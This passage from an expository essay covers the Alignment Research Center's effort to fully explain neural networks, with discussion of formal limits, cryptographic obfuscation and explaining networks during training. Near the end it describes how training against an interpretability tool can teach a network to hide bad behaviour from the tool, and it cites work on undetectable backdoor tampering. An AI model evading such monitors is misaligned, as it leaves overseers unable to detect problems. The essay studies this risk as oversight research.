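For GPT-2 the limits grew in later layers, arguably until the features could no longer be interpreted meaningfully. Deliberate searches for bad cases also found greater differences in later layers, so loose proofs were not the only cause. Retraining one replacement network, at layer 6, reduced the guaranteed limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to remain among the strongest. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 itself may be the cause, since replacing a single word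 with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21 per cent of cases.

A related approach is to look for a smaller circuit inside the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, present algorithms that find such circuits and prove that they agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Like Ladner and Althoff's limits, these guarantees apply to chosen regions and do not give the model's average behaviour over an entire input distribution.

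### Where complete explanation stops

By ARC's standard, the size limit for completely explaining a network currently lies somewhere between 32 and 432 weights. The networks that find the largest of four numbers are much bigger, but they have been only partly explained. Even the second-best proof leaves almost five percentage points of their accuracy unaccounted for, and Gross and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to bound the part that copies numbers to the output.

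The number of weights in a network is also a poor guide to how hard the network is to explain. Researchers can account for most of the accuracy of those attention networks, which have 8,320 weights each, but have no comparable account of the recurrent network, which has 432. A likely reason is that attention compares all the numbers in one step, while the recurrent network applies the same weights ten times, and errors in describing one step carry over to the next.

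The limit may partly reflect how people look for explanations. At 32 bits per weight, 432 weights take up about 14,000 bits, so an explanation that met ARC's standard could contain thousands of details. People are unlikely to find these by hand, so ARC wants an algorithm to find them. The failure to explain the 432-weight network therefore doesn't rule out such an explanation. But language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, and ARC regards fully understanding these small networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

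## Whether the structure can be recovered from a finished network

A short explanation can exist for decades without anyone finding it. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations used for digital signatures. Each of the main curves comes with a 160-bit *seed*. Anyone can scramble the seed with the standard function SHA-1 and check that the result gives one of the curve's coefficients.

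The seeds look random, and the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied them with no explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Some cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that they had some reason to, because the NSA put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator.

The best available explanation for the NIST elliptic curve seeds was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made them by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody could find the right sentence, even after the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for it. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this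 theory. In under half an hour, Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by rewriting the program and obtaining the same seeds. For example, if drand48 starts from the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd string of 20 bytes is the seed of the curve P-256.

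The search was feasible because drand48 is a weak generator. It stores a 48-bit number, and at each step it multiplies this number by one constant, adds another, and keeps the last 48 bits. Successive outputs are therefore related by simple linear relations, and a single seed has more than three times as many bits as the stored number. According to Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026), Claude recognised the generator from a pattern in the high-order bits, then worked out the stored number with LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points).

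Starting the generator from the clock narrowed the search further. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and every seed on Valsorda's list is among the first 7,026 strings from its starting time. Someone who suspected both drand48 and the clock could have generated all these strings, about nine trillion bytes, and searched them for the seeds.

The answer is also easy to check. The probability that a random 160-bit string would match one of the candidates is only about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, so chance can't plausibly explain a match.

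Valsorda's program finds 21 seeds that pass every known test, but only ten of them appear in the standards. Valsorda suggests that the cause was a bug or a checking step that used up random numbers, but has found no explanation that fits well. Even so, the NSA's choice of time and candidate gave it barely 30 bits of freedom, far fewer than the 70 or so needed for the attack that had worried people.

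If the NSA had used a strong generator with a secret 256-bit key, the seeds would still have had a short explanation, but no known method could have found it.

### Finding the shortest fast program

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but the time-bounded version can be computed. To find the shortest program that prints a string within t steps, we can run every program of up to roughly the string's length for t steps each. However, the number of programs grows exponentially with the string's length.

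*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) shows that whether an efficient alternative exists depends on whether one-way functions exist. Let Kᵗ(x) be the time-bounded complexity of an n-bit string x, where the time limit t is a polynomial in n and at least 1.1n. One-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ(x) wrong for at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings once n is large enough.

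One half of the proof uses a function f that takes a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, runs the program for t steps, and returns ℓ along with whatever the program printed. Someone who could efficiently invert f could compute Kᵗ(x) by trying to invert (1, x), then (2, x), and so on. The first ℓ for which they succeeded would be Kᵗ(x).

An inverter that very rarely fails on the outputs of f must also succeed for most random strings of length n. A string's shortest program is at most a constant number of bits longer than the string, so if we choose ℓ and the program at random, f returns any given string x together with its complexity with a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ divided by some multiple of n. Coin flips produce x with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is larger by at most a factor of that multiple. So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, f is hard to invert on at least a noticeable share of its outputs, and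 a standard construction turns such a function into a full one-way function.

For the other half, we build a pseudorandom generator from a one-way function. Each of the generator's outputs has a short, fast program that contains the seed, while most random strings have no short, fast program. An algorithm that computed Kᵗ could therefore distinguish the two. But an algorithm could be right about most strings and still be wrong about these outputs, because they are so rare. Liu and Pass solve this by building a generator whose outputs are much less rare.

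A network's weights are also a string, so if one-way functions exist, we cannot count on an efficient method for finding the shortest fast description of any given weights. The theorem behind this is a limited problem for ARC's programme, because it is about strings of coin flips, and ARC needs only a description good enough for an estimator to match sampling. Pseudorandom strings are a more serious problem, because no efficient method can find even a moderately short description of them.

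### Programs that hide how they work

Someone could also hide a program's structure on purpose. An *obfuscator* rewrites a program into a different one that computes the same function. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* requires that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart.

For example, suppose two circuits both add numbers modulo 59 and are padded to the same size. One turns the numbers into angles, like the trained networks that Yip and colleagues studied. The other looks up the answer in a list of all 3,481 possible sums. After obfuscation, no efficient method could tell which circuit was which. The first would still have an explanation, namely the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices, but nobody could reliably recover it from the obfuscated circuit.

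The same would apply to a network's weights, because a network can implement any circuit of roughly its own size. ARC wrote in its 2026 overview that most cryptographers believe this kind of obfuscation is possible, which would make ordinary analysis of finished weights "hopeless in the worst case". The overview describes obfuscation as hiding everything except a program's inputs and outputs. That is a stronger property than ARC's argument needs, and Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001 that it is impossible for some programs. Goldwasser and three colleagues showed in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that tampering with a network can be undetectable to anyone with limited computing power.

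In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm, found by AI, that solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. But such an algorithm can still be very slow. One that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, for example, would need about 7 × 10³⁰ steps for 1,024 variables. One-way functions need to resist only algorithms that run in polynomial time, so they may still exist.

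Obfuscation needs stronger assumptions. The best-known construction, from *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021), assumes that no algorithm can solve any of four problems in up to 2^(kᶜ) steps, where k is the size of the problem and c is some constant above zero. A 2^o(n) algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself contradict this assumption, but a much faster one would.

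One of the four problems involves lattices and another involves elliptic curves. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the algorithm does not break the US post-quantum standards. The algorithm matters little for this obfuscator, because a large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve part anyway.

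In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the two companies said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the weaknesses affect the assumptions behind obfuscation.

The case for one-way functions is stronger than the case for obfuscation because there are many candidate one-way functions and only one has to be secure, while this obfuscator depends on all four of its assumptions.

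### Explaining a network while it trains

ARC proposes building the explanation during training and adding to it whenever the network acquires new structure. The curve seeds show why this could be much easier than recovering it from the finished network. Anyone who had noted the time when the program ran in 1997 would have had the explanation without further work.

ARC has a "train and explain" version of its matching sampling principle, the conjecture that an estimator given suitable advice can do as well as sampling without assuming that unseen outputs resemble seen ones. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a string of random bits s into a network's weights. These bits determine the starting weights and the order of the training data. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining algorithm A that turns the same bits into an explanation, in at most a fixed multiple of T's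 running time. The estimator G then has to satisfy

E[(G(T(s), A(s), c, ε) − μ)²] ≤ ε² E[V],

where c is the context, μ is the network's true average output in that context, and V is the variance of the output. The average E is over random contexts and random training runs. As in the main version, G can take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.

If A takes as long as T, training and explaining the network takes twice as long as training alone. ARC considers the extra time small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. It also expects that if T has limited memory, an A with the same limit will be enough.

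An explainer A that has the same random bits as T can sometimes explain a network even if T has obfuscated it. If T trains a readable network and then obfuscates it, A can repeat the training and keep the readable version as the explanation.

But the conjecture is only that a suitable A exists for each T, and finding it could be a separate problem. Suppose T only copies out a program that someone obfuscated earlier. A suitable A might have the original program built in, but nobody without the original would know how to write A. In practice, ARC needs a single method that works for gradient descent, the standard way of training networks. Developers who start from an older network would also need a record of its training, or would have to repeat that training.

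ARC wants the explanation to include every fact the network learns. For example, a network might learn that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. If it then proposed using them, an estimator that lacked this fact could miss the danger. ARC thinks extracting all such facts from a finished network would be infeasible, but collecting them during training is probably possible. It acknowledges that collecting them this way is loosely like training a second model that is known to be honest.

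### Why the estimator can trust its advice

G does not need to check its explanation, unlike a proof checker, which has to reject false proofs. The developer runs A, and the accuracy condition already covers the explanations A produces. If these were often misleading, the average error would be too large and A would not meet the condition.

Requiring proof would also exclude some useful explanations. If a network is chosen from many because its average happens to be extreme, it contains no short proof of that average, as with the most extreme of many tables of coin flips. An explainer with access to the selection process can still include this selection in its explanation, and G can use that information to adjust its estimate.

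ARC normally wants an explanation to describe structure and leave accidents for the estimator to compute. But if training selected a network because of an accident, the selection is a fact about training, and the explanation should include it.

The argument holds only if A can be trusted, so it would not justify accepting an explanation from the network itself or from a developer with a reason to mislead.

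### A network with one trained layer

ARC's most concrete attempt at such an explanation is a partial result for networks with one very wide hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. Training changes only the output weights, and the other weights are random. The goal is an estimator that matches sampling for every setting of the output weights.

Let f be the value that enters the final activation function. From the cumulants of f, ARC can estimate the network's average output. To find them, it approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs. A small example is

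f = 2 + 3x₁ + 4x₂ + x₁x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of f is 2, and its variance is 3² + 4² + 1² = 26. The third cumulant, which measures lopsidedness, is 6 × 3 × 4 × 1 = 72. It is not zero because x₁x₂ tends to be positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign.

With more inputs, the coefficients fill large tables. For ten inputs, the table of degree-three coefficients has 1,000 entries. Each cumulant is an infinite sum of products of entries from these tables, matched up in every possible way.

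The tables are the explanation. They fit within the permitted length if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of runs sampling would use. ARC believes an algorithm can learn the tables alongside ordinary training, in time proportional to the length of the training record.

In 2025 ARC could add up the products by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. For smaller hidden layers, it was looking for ways to recognise early which products are too small to matter. It did not know whether the finished method would be faster than sampling in practice.

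So even in this setting, ARC knows what the explanation should contain but not how to use it efficiently. The setting also leaves out much of what makes trained networks difficult. Training cannot create new features in the hidden layer, which stays random, and there are no later layers where errors could build up.

### Structured weights plus random weights

For deeper networks, Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected to reduce the loss, and a random part. This is the same idea as Tao's split between structure and randomness. Wu and colleagues leave the details to future work, but the arithmetic of gradient descent shows how a record of training could help.

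A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. When gradient descent adjusts the layer for a single training example, it changes each weight by the product of two numbers, one for the weight's input and one for its output. So 2,000 numbers describe the entire change. After 100 such steps, 200,000 numbers are enough to describe the total change, which is a fifth of the number of weights.

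Someone who watched the training could list these changes separately from the random starting weights, but a finished network contains only their sum. Large changes may still stand out, like the main pattern in the attention scores of the networks that find the largest number in a list, but small ones can be indistinguishable from the random weights.

After 500 steps the list contains a million numbers and is no longer compact. Real training takes many more steps, so the explainer would have to summarise the changes. It also cannot treat the starting weights as fresh random numbers, because gradient descent used them to calculate every change. Wu and colleagues' guarantees for random networks do not cover weights that depend on each other in this way.

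### Does ordinary training hide anything?

The argument from obfuscation concerns the worst case. Obfuscators are elaborate constructions, and nobody has shown that gradient descent produces anything like them by itself. Researchers have studied the finished weights of many modular addition networks and worked out how those networks operate. ARC also allows that some trained systems may need no explanation. One example is the problem on which it first tested its approach, about random vectors and a list of directions. An estimator might not need advice for this problem even if training chose the directions.

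The worst case matters more if training rewards concealment. Suppose developers use a tool that examines a network's internals to detect bad behaviour, and then train the network until the tool finds nothing. The training may remove the behaviour, or it may just change the weights so that the tool no longer detects it. ARC therefore believes that such tools will be reliable under such training only if they use a record of it.

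But a record is useful only if we know what to look for in it. ARC could not fully explain its 432-weight network, even though nobody had obfuscated it and ARC could train similar networks as often as it liked. ARC says in its overview that it has no "periodic table of every type of structure" and does not completely understand how to use structure once someone points it out. It does not fully understand any non-trivial case. For now, this lack of a method is a more immediate obstacle than cryptography.

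The Alignment Research Center thinks researchers have spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding very complex ones. Two large teams have moved further away from full understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now concentrates on monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes reading their internal activity more urgent.

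These decisions are weak evidence that full explanations cannot be found. Both teams were looking for explanations that people could understand, and Lindsey's reasons are largely about what safety work needs now. The teams' new work can still benefit from partial information from a finished network, for example to investigate why a model misbehaved. ARC wants a full explanation for a different task, which is estimating how often a model will misbehave on inputs nobody has tried.

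In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano separates ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and he thinks this is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

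His argument for the second bet comes from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, so perhaps it can also find their explanations.

One weakness of the analogy is that mathematicians choose which problems to work on and may neglect those that look hopeless. The second bet also fails for some finished objects if one-way functions exist, because a computer can then quickly generate a pseudorandom string from a seed that cannot feasibly be recovered from the string. A record of the computation would contain the seed, so the second bet is much more plausible for an explainer that watches training than for one that sees only the finished weights.
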